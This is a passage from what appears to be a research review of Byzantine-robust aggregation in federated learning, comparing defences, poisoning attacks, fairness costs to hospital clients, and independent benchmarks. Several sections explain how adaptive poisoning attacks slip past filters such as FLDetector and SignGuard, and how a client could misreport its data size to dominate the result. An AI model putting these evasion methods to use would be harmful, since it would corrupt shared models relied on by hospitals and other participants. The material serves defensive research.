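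Used alone, FreqFed resisted inner-product manipulation and a backdoor attack called Neurotoxin when each was tried separately, but failed when half of the attackers used one and half used the other. The combined defences avoided such failures. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, their average loss across the different attacks stayed below 10 points even when 30 to 50 per cent of clients were malicious.

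Yue and colleagues then developed TrapSetter, an attack on their own defence. The attackers look for a model that performs badly but is close to the one honest training would produce, and steer the server towards it. The poisoned updates don't need the unusual length, flipped signs or added noise that the combined rules were good at catching. Against the version of the defence with clean data, TrapSetter increased the loss by 5 to 15 points more than other attacks did when at least 30 per cent of clients were malicious. The attack assumes that the attackers can see all the clients' data.

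Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, use clients that the server already knows to be honest to set the boundary. Each round, the server:

1. finds the two directions in which the updates vary most, and ignores all the others;
2. sets a radius equal to the distance between two of the known honest clients, choosing a fairly close pair;
3. groups updates by linking those within that radius of one another, and identifies the honest group from the known honest clients;
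4. drops any member of the group that is more than three radii from every known honest client, which stops attackers from forming a long chain outwards;
5. groups the remaining updates again with some artificial ones added near the edge, so that honest outliers have something to link to, and averages the real updates in the honest group.

If honest updates shrink during training, so does the radius, and attackers can't enlarge it by spreading out.

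Zhang and colleagues tested this against attackers who decide each round whether to poison their update. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, accuracy was 81.6 per cent without an attack. With 60 per cent of clients malicious, it was 80.7 per cent under A Little Is Enough and 80.4 per cent under Min-Max. Under those two attacks, accuracy with every other method, including FLTrust, fell to about 20 per cent or less.

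Most of the alternatives need an honest majority, so the comparison at 60 per cent malicious clients favours EnCAgg. The attack is also weaker than it would be if those clients poisoned every update, because they switch between honest and poisoned ones. If each of the 12 malicious clients poisoned its update half of the time, an average round would have six poisoned updates out of 20. In a test on news recommendation, removing the artificial updates lowered performance by only about 0.1 points, so the known honest clients probably account for most of the defence's effect.

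EnCAgg's most obvious weakness is that the server examines updates in only two directions. Zhang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack in which poisoned updates resemble honest ones in those two directions and differ in the rest. EnCAgg reached 97.5 per cent accuracy with 10 per cent of clients malicious. With 60 per cent malicious, it reached 94.7 per cent, while the alternatives fell to between 70 and 76 per cent. Zhang and colleagues don't name the dataset, but it was probably MNIST, since their CIFAR-10 model never exceeded about 82 per cent.

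That is a good result, but the attack was fairly mild. Even plain averaging kept 95.5 per cent accuracy with 10 per cent of clients malicious, so the attackers may have held back a lot of damage to stay hidden. The theory gives little reason to expect the defence to hold against a stronger attack. Zhang and colleagues' bound on how far an accepted update can be from an honest one grows with the number of parameters, and the network they used for CIFAR-10 has about 11 million.

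The server also needs at least two clients known to be honest. A group of hospitals might be able to agree on two members that everyone trusts. A company training on phones would have to supply trusted devices of its own and include them in every round.

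## What accuracy does filtering cost, and which honest clients bear it?

A server that filters for attackers discards honest updates when there are no attackers. If only the five honest clients from the example took part and the server used a trimmed mean with f̂ = 1, it would output (0.90, 0.10) instead of their mean, (0.80, 0.22). The second coordinate falls by more than half because most of it came from client 5. The loss depends on how many attackers the server assumes and how much the honest clients differ.

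### Choosing f̂

The server rarely knows f, so it has to guess, and Chen and colleagues worked out what a wrong guess can cost. If f̂ is below f, the error can be unlimited. If f̂ is at least f, the robustness coefficient κ can't be lower than

f̂/(n − f − f̂),

and Krum combined with nearest-neighbour mixing stays within 84 times that figure.

The argument is the same as for the lower bound when the server knows f. Suppose there are 20 clients, all honest, and the server assumes f̂ = 8. Twelve clients send 0 and eight send 1. A robust rule has to output 0 because the eight could be attackers, but the true mean is 0.4. The squared error is 0.16, which is two thirds of the variance of 0.24.

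These are the lowest possible coefficients for 20 clients.

| Assumed f̂ | No attackers | Four attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | no limit |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

In a remark on the case without attackers, Chen and colleagues give the bound as f̂/(n − 2f̂), evidently by mistake. That would be 2 for f̂ = 8, whereas their general formula and table both give f̂/(n − f̂), or 0.67, which agrees with the example.

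Without attackers, the trimmed mean reaches this bound exactly. The coefficient is 0.82 for the coordinate-wise median with 20 clients, and 1 for the geometric median. Neither median lets the server set f̂, so a server that uses one of them always accepts the accuracy loss that comes with near-maximum protection.

The error carries over into training. Chen and colleagues construct cases in which the squared honest gradient averages at least f̂G²/(n − f − f̂), however long training lasts. The error from a high f̂ therefore grows with the heterogeneity G² and disappears if all honest clients have the same data.

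Their experiments show the same pattern. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, using a trimmed mean to combine the updates. There were either no attackers or four who sent random noise. The figures are accuracy in per cent, and guessing would give 10.

| Assumed f̂ | No attackers, very uneven data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very uneven data | Four attackers, similar data |
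|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 79.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Assuming seven attackers when there are none lowers accuracy by about two points if clients have similar data and by 22 if their data is very uneven. Underestimating the number of attackers is far worse. When there are four and the server assumes three, accuracy is 43 to 50 points lower than with the correct guess. The attackers' noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so it has the same sign for all four in about one coordinate in eight. In those coordinates the server trims only three of the four attackers' values, and the remaining one is enough to ruin training.

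With very uneven data and f̂ = 4, the model surprisingly did better with four attackers (54.6) than with none (48.5). The server keeps eight values per coordinate in both cases. Without attackers, it keeps eight of 16 honest values, but with four attackers, trimming removes most of the noise, so the server keeps up to eight of 12 honest values and loses a smaller share of them. Random noise is also about the easiest attack to trim, so the table is better evidence of how much accuracy is lost by trimming than of how strong the defence is.

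If in doubt, a server should guess high. Wang and colleagues go further and suggest setting f̂ to the largest number the rule can tolerate, just under half of the clients. That seems too high, because the coefficients they prove for the Huber rule and their truncated rule grow with f̂. For 20 clients, their formula gives 1 at f̂ = 2, 79 at f̂ = 8 and 359 at f̂ = 9. These are upper bounds, and the real errors may be much smaller. But the radius, measured from the true honest mean, also shrinks from 3 times the typical (root-mean-square) honest distance at f̂ = 2 to 1.1 times at f̂ = 9. An honest update at twice the typical distance would be left unchanged at f̂ = 2, but at f̂ = 9 the truncated rule would discard it and the Huber rule would clip it.

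### No client is typical

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a digit classifier with 20 clients, no attackers, and some digits much rarer than others. They compared splitting the data randomly among clients with giving clients different digits.

| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% |
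| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |

According to Karimireddy and colleagues, accuracy below 90 per cent corresponds to learning the two or three most common digits and ignoring the rest. The cause is similar to the one in their test with one image per gradient, where the same three rules also favoured the most common digits. Larger batches would solve the problem in that test, but they don't help when each client holds different digits, because they remove noise from each client's gradient and still leave no client representing the whole dataset.

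An attacker can make this bias worse without sending anything abnormal. In the mimic attack, introduced in the same paper by Karimireddy and colleagues, every Byzantine client copies the update of one honest client. The copies are identical to the original, so no filter can separate them, and the copied client's data count several times. With five attackers among 25 clients, balanced digit classes and different data on each client, accuracy was 37 per cent with Krum, 64 with the median and 79 with the geometric median. Plain averaging reached 93 per cent and centred clipping 92. The attack did almost no harm when clients had similar data, so the damage came from the rule's existing tendency to exclude some honest clients.

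### Bucketing

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is to mix the clients' updates before filtering them. In each round, the server:

1. shuffles the updates and deals them into groups, or buckets, of s;
2. averages the updates in each bucket;
3. applies a rule such as the median to the averages.

Suppose that of 21 honest clients, 11 send 1 and 10 send −1. The median is 1, but the mean is about 0.05. If the server pairs the clients at random and averages each pair, about half of the pairs combine a 1 with a −1 and average to 0, so the median of the averages is almost always 0. The server reshuffles the clients every round, so it doesn't ignore the same ones each time.

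Bucketing cuts the expected squared distance between honest inputs by a factor of s, the bucket size. But a single attacker contaminates a whole bucket, so the Byzantine share of the inputs can also rise by a factor of s. With 20 clients in pairs, four attackers can contaminate at most four of the ten buckets. Five attackers can contaminate half of them, and with random pairing this would happen in 52 per cent of rounds. Wang and colleagues found the same limit on handwritten digits. The rules they tested with bucketing failed when more than four of the 20 clients were attackers, while the same rules without bucketing could tolerate at least six.

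Results below that limit are mixed too. *Fixing by Mixing* tested bucketing with four attackers among 17 clients and very uneven data. Bucketing raised the worst accuracy across five attacks from 10 to 36 per cent for Krum, from 19 to 43 for the median and from 27 to 43 for the trimmed mean, but lowered it from 58 to 40 for the geometric median. Nearest-neighbour mixing gave a higher worst accuracy than bucketing with all four rules.

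Bucketing raised the median's accuracy from 64 to 94 per cent against the mimic attack, but lowered the geometric median's from 92 to 40 per cent against the A Little Is Enough attack. The drop may have occurred because four attackers who shift their updates in the same direction can move four of the nine bucket averages that way. The shuffle can also group similar clients together by chance, which leaves the bucket averages as far apart as the clients' updates were.

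A very small federation has too few clients to fill the buckets. Malkani points out that the server needs more than 2f buckets, where f is the number of attackers. Four hospitals make two pairs, so one attacker contaminates half of the inputs. Six hospitals make three pairs, which is enough for one attacker but not for two.

### What filtering cost in three hospital federations

Most of these experiments divide a standard image dataset among artificial clients. Malkani's audit, a single-author preprint, uses FLamby's medical data on heart disease (four hospitals), breast cancer survival (six regions) and skin lesions (six centres), keeping the original split between institutions. It covers eight rules, including plain averaging, in versions that weight clients equally and versions that weight them by how much data they have. Each client and each pair of clients took a turn as the attacker.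 The audit took 54,214 training runs.

Malkani also ran every rule with f̂ = 1 and no attackers to measure how much the defences alone reduce performance. These are the results with equal votes. For heart disease, the measure is accuracy; for breast cancer, it is the share of patient pairs that the model ranks correctly by survival; and for skin lesions, it is accuracy averaged over lesion types. Bulyan couldn't run because it needs at least seven clients.

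| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |
| Multi-Krum | – | 81.2 | 48.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 | 79.7 | 44.2 |
| Krum | – | 69.0 | 23.2 |

On skin lesions, centred clipping barely lowered accuracy, the two medians lowered it by about five points, and Krum lowered it drastically. On heart disease, most of the robust rules were more accurate than the plain average. This is probably because every robust rule reduced the influence of the Swiss client, which has 6 per cent of the training patients but a quarter of the weight in the plain average.

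However, an equal-vote average is a weak baseline. FedAvg normally weights clients by how much data they have, and with weights it scored 74.3, 82.6 and 54.8. Compared with that weighted average, equal-vote centred clipping loses 5.4 points on skin lesions, rather than the 0.2 it loses against the equal-vote average. Malkani also chose the clipping radius by starting from the median distance of honest updates and checking alternatives on validation data. A server under attack couldn't compute that median because it can't tell which updates are honest.

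When one hospital attacked the skin-lesion federation, plain averaging lost a mean of 9.4 points, falling to 40.2, while the robust rules lost between 2.2 and 5.5. The median had scored only 44.3 without an attack, so it scored at most 42.1 under attack, compared with at least 43.9 for centred clipping. On heart disease, the robust rules scored between 64.1 and 65.0 under attack and plain averaging scored 64.3, so the defences provided little benefit with only four, equally weighted hospitals.

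### Which hospitals lost influence

To test whether filters hurt the smallest clients, Malkani compared each hospital's effective weight in the aggregate with its nominal share, which is one sixth in a federation of six. When hospitals had equal votes, the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping all gave less influence to those whose updates were farther from the consensus. A hospital's size mattered only where it was correlated with that distance.

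In the heart disease data, the outlier was the smallest hospital, Switzerland, which had 30 training patients and kept between 49 and 66 per cent of its nominal influence. In the skin lesion data, the outlier was Centre 0, the largest. It has 53.4 per cent of the images, but the median gave it about 8 per cent of the weight and the geometric median about 7 per cent. The smallest centre, with 351 images, got more than a quarter of the weight. Under the geometric median, the smallest centre's accuracy rose from 77 to 91 per cent, while the federation's average fell by more than five points.

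Rules that select whole updates did more harm. On skin lesions, Multi-Krum never used centre 3, which has about 10 per cent of the images, and accuracy at the worst-served centre was 37 per cent, compared with 44 under plain averaging. On breast cancer, Krum chose Canada, the smallest region, in roughly 73 per cent of rounds. The model therefore learned mostly from Canada's 40 patients, which explains much of Krum's 13-point loss.

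### When one hospital has most of the data

Weighting by data share raised the plain average accuracy on all three datasets. On heart disease the average rose by 3.4 points, but accuracy at the worst-served hospital fell from 66.6 to 63.0 per cent.

Weights can do much more harm inside a robust rule. To find a weighted median, the server sorts the values in each coordinate and takes the one at which the running total of weights passes one half. The hospital at centre 0 has 53.4 per cent of the weight, so the total always passes one half at its value, and the server copies its update in every coordinate. The weighted geometric median also equals centre 0's update, because the other five centres' combined pull is at most 0.466, less than centre 0's 0.534.

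The other centres then have no influence on the model, even when every centre is honest. Centre 1's accuracy on its own patients was 43 per cent with the weighted median, compared with 74 per cent with weighted averaging. Malkani also measured how well each model worked at a hospital that stayed out of training. Under most rules, staying out reduced accuracy at that hospital, by as much as 42 points on skin lesions. Under the weighted median and geometric median, centres 1 to 5 lost less than one point, because they had been contributing almost nothing to the model.

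If centre 0 is the attacker, the server adopts the poisoned update unchanged. Accuracy with the weighted median fell to about 12 per cent, close to guessing. Six clients are enough to tolerate one attacker under every rule except Bulyan, but the number of clients doesn't help when the rule weights hospitals by how many images they have. Zhao, Yu and Wan allow for this in their analysis of the Huber method by measuring the Byzantine share as the larger of the fraction of clients and the fraction of data. Their thresholds also limit each client's pull in proportion to the square root of its dataset's size. By that formula, centre 0's maximum pull would be 34 per cent of the total, too little to dictate the result, but nobody seems to have tried the method on these data.

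Malkani assumes that hospitals report their sizes truthfully. Shi and colleagues describe attackers who have little data and claim a normal amount, or who have a normal amount and claim far more. The centre with 351 images could make itself the dictator by claiming to have more than 18,246.

Malkani advises keeping the weights out of the filtering step. The server can trim or select by counting clients, then weight those that remain. With centre 0 attacking, the weighted trimmed mean built this way lost only 3.0 points to the attack itself.

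### Poisoned updates or missing data?

When a large hospital turns malicious, the federation receives its poisoned updates and loses its honest ones. To separate the two effects, Malkani repeated the training without the attacking hospital. The absent hospital still drew its batches from the shared random sequence, so the others trained on the same batches as before. The drop from the clean run to this control comes from the missing data, and any further drop under attack comes from the attacker. These are the changes in points when centre 0 attacked the skin-lesion federation.

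| Rule | Missing data | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −10.6 | −8.5 |
| Median | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Trimmed mean | −9.1 | −2.3 |
| Geometric median | −7.7 | −3.3 |
| Centred clipping | −10.4 | −2.9 |
| Multi-Krum | −13.5 | +2.0 |
| Weighted median | −11.4 | −25.1 |
| Weighted geometric median | −14.6 | −19.5 |
| Weighted centred clipping | −15.6 | −16.1 |

Most of the apparent failure of the equal-vote rules comes from losing half of the images, which no aggregation rule could prevent. Missing data explained an even larger share of the loss on heart disease. When either of the two largest hospitals attacked, the median, geometric median and centred clipping lost 15 to 19 points because of missing data and at most 2.6 because of the attack.

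Multi-Krum appears to benefit from the attack because a weakness in the method makes the control run worse than it needs to be. The server still assumes one attacker (f̂ = 1) in the control run, so it drops one of the five remaining honest centres. In the attacked run it drops centre 0 and keeps all five, including centre 3, which it otherwise drops. The same problem must make the trimmed mean look somewhat better than it is. It doesn't affect the plain average, which doesn't use f̂ and still lost 10.6 points when centre 0 was absent, so the main finding stands.

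This applies only to federations that depend heavily on one or two members. In the breast-cancer federation, where the largest region has 29 per cent of the patients, missing data caused a loss of 2 to 6 points, and the attack often caused a larger one. There too, weighting inside the rule increased the damage from the attack, from 6.9 to 14.5 points for the geometric median.

The attack column leaves out A Little Is Enough because Malkani built that attack's poisoned update partly from the attacker's own honest update, which would have returned some of the missing data. This stealthy attack harmed individual hospitals, and an average over hospitals would hide much of the harm. In one version on heart disease, the worst-served hospital lost only 0.3 points under plain averaging, but 9.5 under the median and 8.6 under the geometric median.

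The audit covers only linear models, and its skin-lesion model uses image features that a fixed network extracted in advance. The breast-cancer test data include only 32 deaths, so the regional results are noisy. None of the attacks adapts to the defence it faces. But the splits between clients are real, so the finding that filters penalise unusual updates regardless of hospital size is unlikely to be an artefact of how someone divided a dataset.

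### People in the minority

A hospital that loses influence over the model may get one that is less accurate for its patients. If clients with unusual data serve a particular group of people, the loss of accuracy falls on that group. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes work by Touat and others showing that classical robust methods can filter out honest clients with rare data, which particularly affects minority groups. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their own method and call the trade-off between inclusivity and robustness fundamental.

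That may not describe every federation, since centred clipping lost almost no accuracy in several of the tests above, but it does describe the difficult case, in which a rare client and a malicious one send similar updates. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) adds that the effect can build up. A server that favours dominant clients produces a model that fits them better and everyone else worse. The neglected clients' updates may look even more unusual in later rounds, and any scheme that pays clients for useful contributions could punish honest ones for being different.

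Scores based on a client's loss have trouble separating rare data from wrong labels. *FedPCA* (2025) compares clients with each and finds that both have a higher loss than ordinary clients. Fairness methods give high-loss clients more weight so that the model learns to serve them, while robustness methods give them less. Combining the two reduced the influence of wrong labels but also reduced the emphasis on rare data.

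### The cost of each type of boundary

When the server accepts or rejects whole updates, an honest client may contribute nothing for the entire run, as happened to centre 3 under Multi-Krum. When the server filters by coordinate, it can still use some of the client's values. In both cases, f̂ determines how much honest data the server discards when there is no attack.

A soft boundary leaves every client some influence, but the amount can be very small. In the skin-lesion federation, centre 0 kept 83 per cent of its nominal influence under centred clipping but only 43 per cent under the geometric median, less than the 63 per cent it kept under the trimmed mean, a hard rule. How much influence honest clients lose depends on how much of the spread among their updates the server leaves unchanged. A clipping radius wide enough to cover most honest clients affects them little, but it also gives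 more room to an attacker who stays inside it.

The audit included no semi-soft rules. How much accuracy they lose depends on the score and on how steeply the weight falls with it. *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026) compares two existing methods at opposite extremes, using five clients, three of them unreliable. FedASL, which has a steep score that favours clients near the median, gave each unreliable client a weight of 0.31 and each reliable one 0.04, leaving the honest minority with very little influence. FedNolowe has a flatter score, with weights that fall in proportion to a client's loss. It barely distinguished between the two groups, giving the reliable clients 0.23 each and the unreliable ones 0.18 or 0.19.

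All these accuracy losses shrink if honest updates become more alike, and Toso and colleagues try to make them so by having each client fit its own final layer. They prove that the honest clients' gradients for the shared part of the model then differ only because of estimation error and noise. Both fade with more data and training, so the permanent error from heterogeneity disappears. The proof requires a single representation that suits every honest client, so a hospital whose patients need different features would still look like an outlier.

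## How well do the defences hold up in independent tests and real deployments?

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own defence or attack. Defences tend to do worse in independent tests, partly because many of the original tests were easy.

### Six common flaws

Khan and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 50 papers on defences from leading venues and found six recurring flaws.

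| Flaw | How common | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy dataset | about 30% relied on MNIST | Accuracy stays high under attack, whatever the defence |
| Similar data on every client | about 50% | Honest updates cluster tightly, so poisoned ones stand out |
| Slow training algorithm | about 40% used FedSGD | Attackers have more rounds in which to do harm |
| Small federations | only 24% tested a cross-device setting | Problems of scale go unnoticed |
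| Weak attacks | about 40% | The defence looks stronger than it is |
| Overall accuracy only | only 4% gave results for each client | Harm to individual clients stays hidden |

In the abstract, the MNIST figure covers papers that used only MNIST, but in the main text it could also include papers that combined MNIST with harder datasets. Khan and colleagues also found that the papers used only image classification tasks, although next-word prediction on phone keyboards is one of the best-known uses of federated learning.

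These flaws aren't equally serious. A defence meant for ten hospitals doesn't need a cross-device test, and Khan and colleagues accept that cross-silo federations are common. Testing with weak attacks, such as random noise, wrong labels and reversed signs, is a bigger problem, because a defence that stops random noise may do nothing against an attacker who stays close to the honest updates.

### Three defences tested again

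Khan and colleagues measured how much these choices matter by re-testing the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover, usually with 20 per cent of clients malicious. Their main attack was the one that Fang and others designed against the trimmed mean.

On MNIST, with clients training by FedAvg, the attack lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by less than 1 per cent, though elsewhere the paper reports a drop from 98 to 96 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the drop was about 50 per cent, so testing only on MNIST would have missed nearly all of the damage.

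The way researchers divide a dataset among clients also changes the result. One common method, also from Fang and others, sorts clients into groups and gives each group extra examples of one class. Each honest client then has close neighbours, because clients in the same group have almost the same data. A Dirichlet split makes every client's data different. With the most uneven version of each split on Fashion-MNIST, the trimmed mean's accuracy without an attack was 84 per cent for groups and 86 for Dirichlet. Under attack, it fell to 75 per cent for groups and 59 for Dirichlet, so researchers who used only the grouped split would have reported a loss of 9 points instead of 27. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods measure unevenness on different scales. A stronger attack, which searches each round for the largest push that the rule will accept, reduced the Dirichlet result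 to 51 per cent.

FLDetector removes clients whose updates are hard to predict from their history. It classified every client correctly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, even with slightly noisy images or labels. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters divided by writer, it missed every attacker. Khan and colleagues attribute this to differences in people's handwriting, which spread out the honest updates and make poisoned ones harder to distinguish.

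They then designed an adaptive attack. A malicious client works out the update the server will predict for it, then sends that prediction plus a harmful push, P. The length of P is the average distance between clients' predicted and actual updates, so an attacker looks about as predictable as the other clients. The next prediction starts from an update that already contains P, so the pushes can build up over many rounds.

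These are the results with 20 per cent of clients malicious.

| Dataset | Honest clients removed, FedSGD | Attackers missed, FedSGD | Honest clients removed, FedAvg | Attackers missed, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62% | 30% | 6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 33% | 17% | 67% |
| FEMNIST | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In the first MNIST test, which had 100 clients, FLDetector would have removed 36 of the 80 honest clients and none of the 20 attackers. Filtering would therefore have left the server worse off, raising the attackers' share from 20 to 31 per cent. Khan and colleagues ran 32 combinations of dataset, algorithm and number of attackers. FLDetector missed every attacker in 20 of them and caught every attacker in two, according to their table, although they give the second figure as one in the text. These results only measure detection,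 though, and an undetected update that stays very close to the prediction may do little harm.

FedRecover depends on this kind of detection. After an attack, the server removes the clients it believes were malicious and replays the training, estimating most of the honest updates from stored ones and only occasionally asking clients for exact updates. With perfect detection, it raised accuracy on MNIST from 80 to 91 per cent, one point below the original model. It fell 11 points short of the original model on FEMNIST and 19 points short on CIFAR-10. When Khan and colleagues assumed that the server misclassified 30 per cent of both honest and malicious clients, the recovered model scored 67 per cent on FEMNIST, one point above the poisoned model.

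Retraining from scratch on the honest clients may be better than using FedRecover. In one test, retraining reached about 80 per cent accuracy and FedRecover about 76 per cent, with the same number of exact updates. Retraining also avoids storing every client's update from every round, which took about 200 GB even for MNIST.

Overall accuracy can also understate the damage an attack does. Khan and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the examples from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes and attacked the trimmed mean. Overall accuracy was 48 per cent, higher than the 43 per cent under the same attack on balanced data, but accuracy averaged over classes was only 27 per cent. The tenth class raised the overall figure because it made up more than half of the examples and the model still recognised it fairly well.

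### How many clients could an attacker control?

In 2022, Shejwalkar and others argued that researchers had been assuming far more compromised devices than an attacker could realistically compromise. To control 20 per cent of a federation, an attacker would need two hospitals out of ten, or 60,000 phones out of 300,000. According to Khan and colleagues, the 2022 study concluded that federated learning is highly robust in practice, even with simple defences that need little computation.

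Khan and colleagues, who include Shejwalkar, tested this on a larger scale with posts from the programming site Stack Overflow. Each of the roughly 300,000 clients was a real user, and the server sampled 50 of them in each of 1,500 rounds to train a language model. With 20 per cent of clients malicious, the attack did serious damage even though it was designed for smaller federations. With few malicious clients it did no damage, even though the server used a plain average. The paper gives the threshold for "few" as under 5 per cent in one sentence and under 2 per cent in another. The earlier work had found some damage to a plain average on other datasets with only 0.01 per cent malicious clients.

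Even 2 per cent would be about 6,000 devices, so the result is reassuring for an operator of a very large federation. But the plain average is still unsafe. At 2 per cent, the server samples about one attacker per round, and that attacker could reverse the average by sending an update about fifty times the usual length. The result therefore depends on how strong the poisoned updates were. The server also used the Adam optimiser, which may have blunted the attack because it rescales each coordinate's step according to the size of recent ones. An operator relying on the result would still want to limit update length, which adds little overhead.

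The cost argument also depends on the attacker having to break into real phones. If anyone can register clients, the attacker can use fake ones, which are much cheaper. The PoisonedFL attack uses only fake clients. An operator who can verify that each client is a genuine device faces less risk.

Another objection is that many attacks require knowledge that real attackers are unlikely to have. Yue and colleagues mention recent work suggesting that researchers have overstated the severity of attacks, which often assume that attackers can see honest updates or know the aggregation rule. This criticism is fair for A Little Is Enough and Min-Max, but the benchmarks show that some much simpler attacks also do well.

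The large cross-device results are a reason to prefer simple defences for phones, but they don't show that small federations of hospitals or banks can do without strong ones. If one of six hospitals is compromised, 17 per cent of the clients are malicious. An attacker needs to break into only one institution to reach that share, and a faulty data pipeline could cause the same trouble by accident.

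### Do the benchmarks agree?

A shared benchmark runs many rules and attacks in the same software, so differences in the results come from the rules and not the set-up. *Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022) compared six rules under six attacks in about 1,500 runs. It used 30 clients for phone motion-sensor data and 60 for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Every client took part in every round, so the attackers' share, which was up to 40 per cent, stayed the same throughout each run.

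Rules that combine several techniques (DnC, SignGuard and ClippedClustering) generally beat the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. ClippedClustering did best when clients took many local steps. Li and Ngai also helped propose that rule, so this part of the comparison isn't fully independent.

The ranking also changed with the training algorithm. In a sign-flipping attack, each malicious client trains to increase its loss instead of reducing it, which requires no knowledge of other clients or of the defence. On Fashion-MNIST with FedSGD, this attack did little harm under any rule, even when 30 per cent of clients were malicious. With FedAvg and 20 local steps per round, 15 per cent were enough to defeat four of the six rules, and DnC failed with 5 per cent, or three clients out of 60. The A Little Is Enough and Min-Max attacks had strong effects under FedSGD and weaker ones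 under FedAvg.

Khan and colleagues had concluded that FedAvg makes a federation more robust because it finishes in fewer rounds. Their evidence comes from attacks whose updates stay close to the honest ones, and the benchmark results for those attacks support their conclusion. Under sign-flipping, however, FedAvg made the federation less robust in the benchmark, possibly because 20 steps in the wrong direction produce a much more harmful update than one. Li and colleagues point out that the researchers who proposed DnC and SignGuard had tested them only with FedSGD, so they couldn't have found this weakness.

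Li and colleagues also exploited SignGuard's reliance on the proportions of signs. They inverted half of the signs in a poisoned update but kept the proportion of positive signs the same, and the update passed the filter.

Unstable training contributed to some of the failures. When 10 per cent of clients sent random noise on Fashion-MNIST, four of the six aggregation rules failed. Li and colleagues found that the honest clients' gradients had grown out of control, and that gradient clipping and batch normalisation, two common techniques for stabilising training, reduced the problem. A benchmark that omits these techniques would partly measure the instability of training rather than the strength of the defence.

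In *FedSecurity*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2023) used a smaller federation, usually with ten clients, one of them malicious. They justified this size by saying that federations of businesses usually have fewer than ten clients. In their standard attack, malicious clients sent random model parameters. Multi-Krum, averaging five updates, did best and came close to the accuracy without an attack, and it still worked with three attackers. But it failed on Shakespeare text prediction, and FoolsGold failed on FEMNIST. Random parameters are also easy for a distance filter to detect, so Multi-Krum's lead is weak evidence of how it would do against a subtler attack.

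In *Does the Trust Boundary Hold over Time?*, Xu (2026) measured how much each of 13 sites gained from the federation, using artificial patient records and simulated outcomes. Three Canadian and three American sites had only 30 training patients each, and the relationship between symptoms and outcomes at these sites differed from that at the majority. Up to five of the majority sites were malicious and reversed and doubled their updates.

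The table gives the gain in log loss for the worst-off group of honest sites after 600 rounds, compared with each site training alone. Log loss penalises confident mistakes without limit. Guessing 50 per cent for every patient would give a log loss of 0.69, so a gain of −2.74, meaning that log loss rose by 2.74, indicates a model much worse than guessing.

| Method | No attackers | Five of 13 sites malicious |
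|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.023 | −6,057 |
| Geometric median | 0.024 | −33,375 |
| Trimmed mean | −0.002 | −22.5 |
| Median | 0.016 | −11.1 |
| Krum | 0.011 | −2.74 |
| FLTrust | 0.010 | −0.009 |
| FedFomo | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| CS-Gate | 0.019 | 0.020 |

Under the standard rules, every honest group did worse than it would have by training alone, even though fewer than half of the sites were malicious. This is consistent with the theory. With five attackers among 13 clients, no rule can guarantee anything once B², the rate at which disagreement among honest clients grows with the size of the gradient, reaches 0.6, and these sites disagree by design.

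Two methods kept every group's average gain positive, and in both, each site judges the others using its own patients. FedFomo gives more weight to models that lower a site's loss on its own validation data. CS-Gate, Xu's own method, lets a site admit part of another site's model only when there is statistical evidence that it helps. FLTrust came close to keeping every group's average gain positive, but it had 100 trusted records from honest majority sites, which Xu acknowledges as an advantage.

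Xu also measured what each filter let through, which few studies do. With no attackers, FLTrust admitted 29 per cent of the contributions that would have helped the receiving site's current model and the same share of those that would have harmed it. FLAME admitted 58 per cent of the helpful ones and 50 per cent of the harmful ones. A site could therefore learn almost nothing from either method's scores about whether an honest update would be useful to it, though both methods were adapted for this test and neither is designed to predict what will help a particular site. With five attackers, FLTrust admitted 18 per cent of the attackers' contributions and FLAME admitted 20 per cent.

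Tests can also miss problems if they stop too early or use an outdated reference. CS-Gate can compare contributions with a site's current model or with a copy saved after the first 20 rounds. After 600 rounds, a site using the saved copy was still admitting 29 per cent of the contributions that harmed its current model. When it used the current model instead, it admitted only 2 per cent, but it also rejected many contributions that would have improved the older copy.

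These benchmarks give no common ranking. The geometric median is the only robust rule included in all three main comparisons. It did poorly under attack in Li and colleagues' tests and diverged in Xu's. Even without an attack, Han and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy noticeably, while Xu found almost no loss. Krum and its variants are harder to rank. Multi-Krum led in Han and colleagues' tests, Krum did least badly of the older rules in Xu's, and Li and colleagues tested neither.

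González, Guerraoui and others released the ByzFL library in 2025. According to Xu, it instead scores each rule by its worst result across several attacks. This suits situations where the attacker chooses the method, and it would penalise a rule like FLAME, which withstood BAPerturb but not every older attack.

### Filtering updates that the server can't see

Most of these rules need to examine each client's update, but an update can reveal the data behind it. Many federations therefore consider secure aggregation. *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) describes it as hiding individual updates from the server without adding noise.

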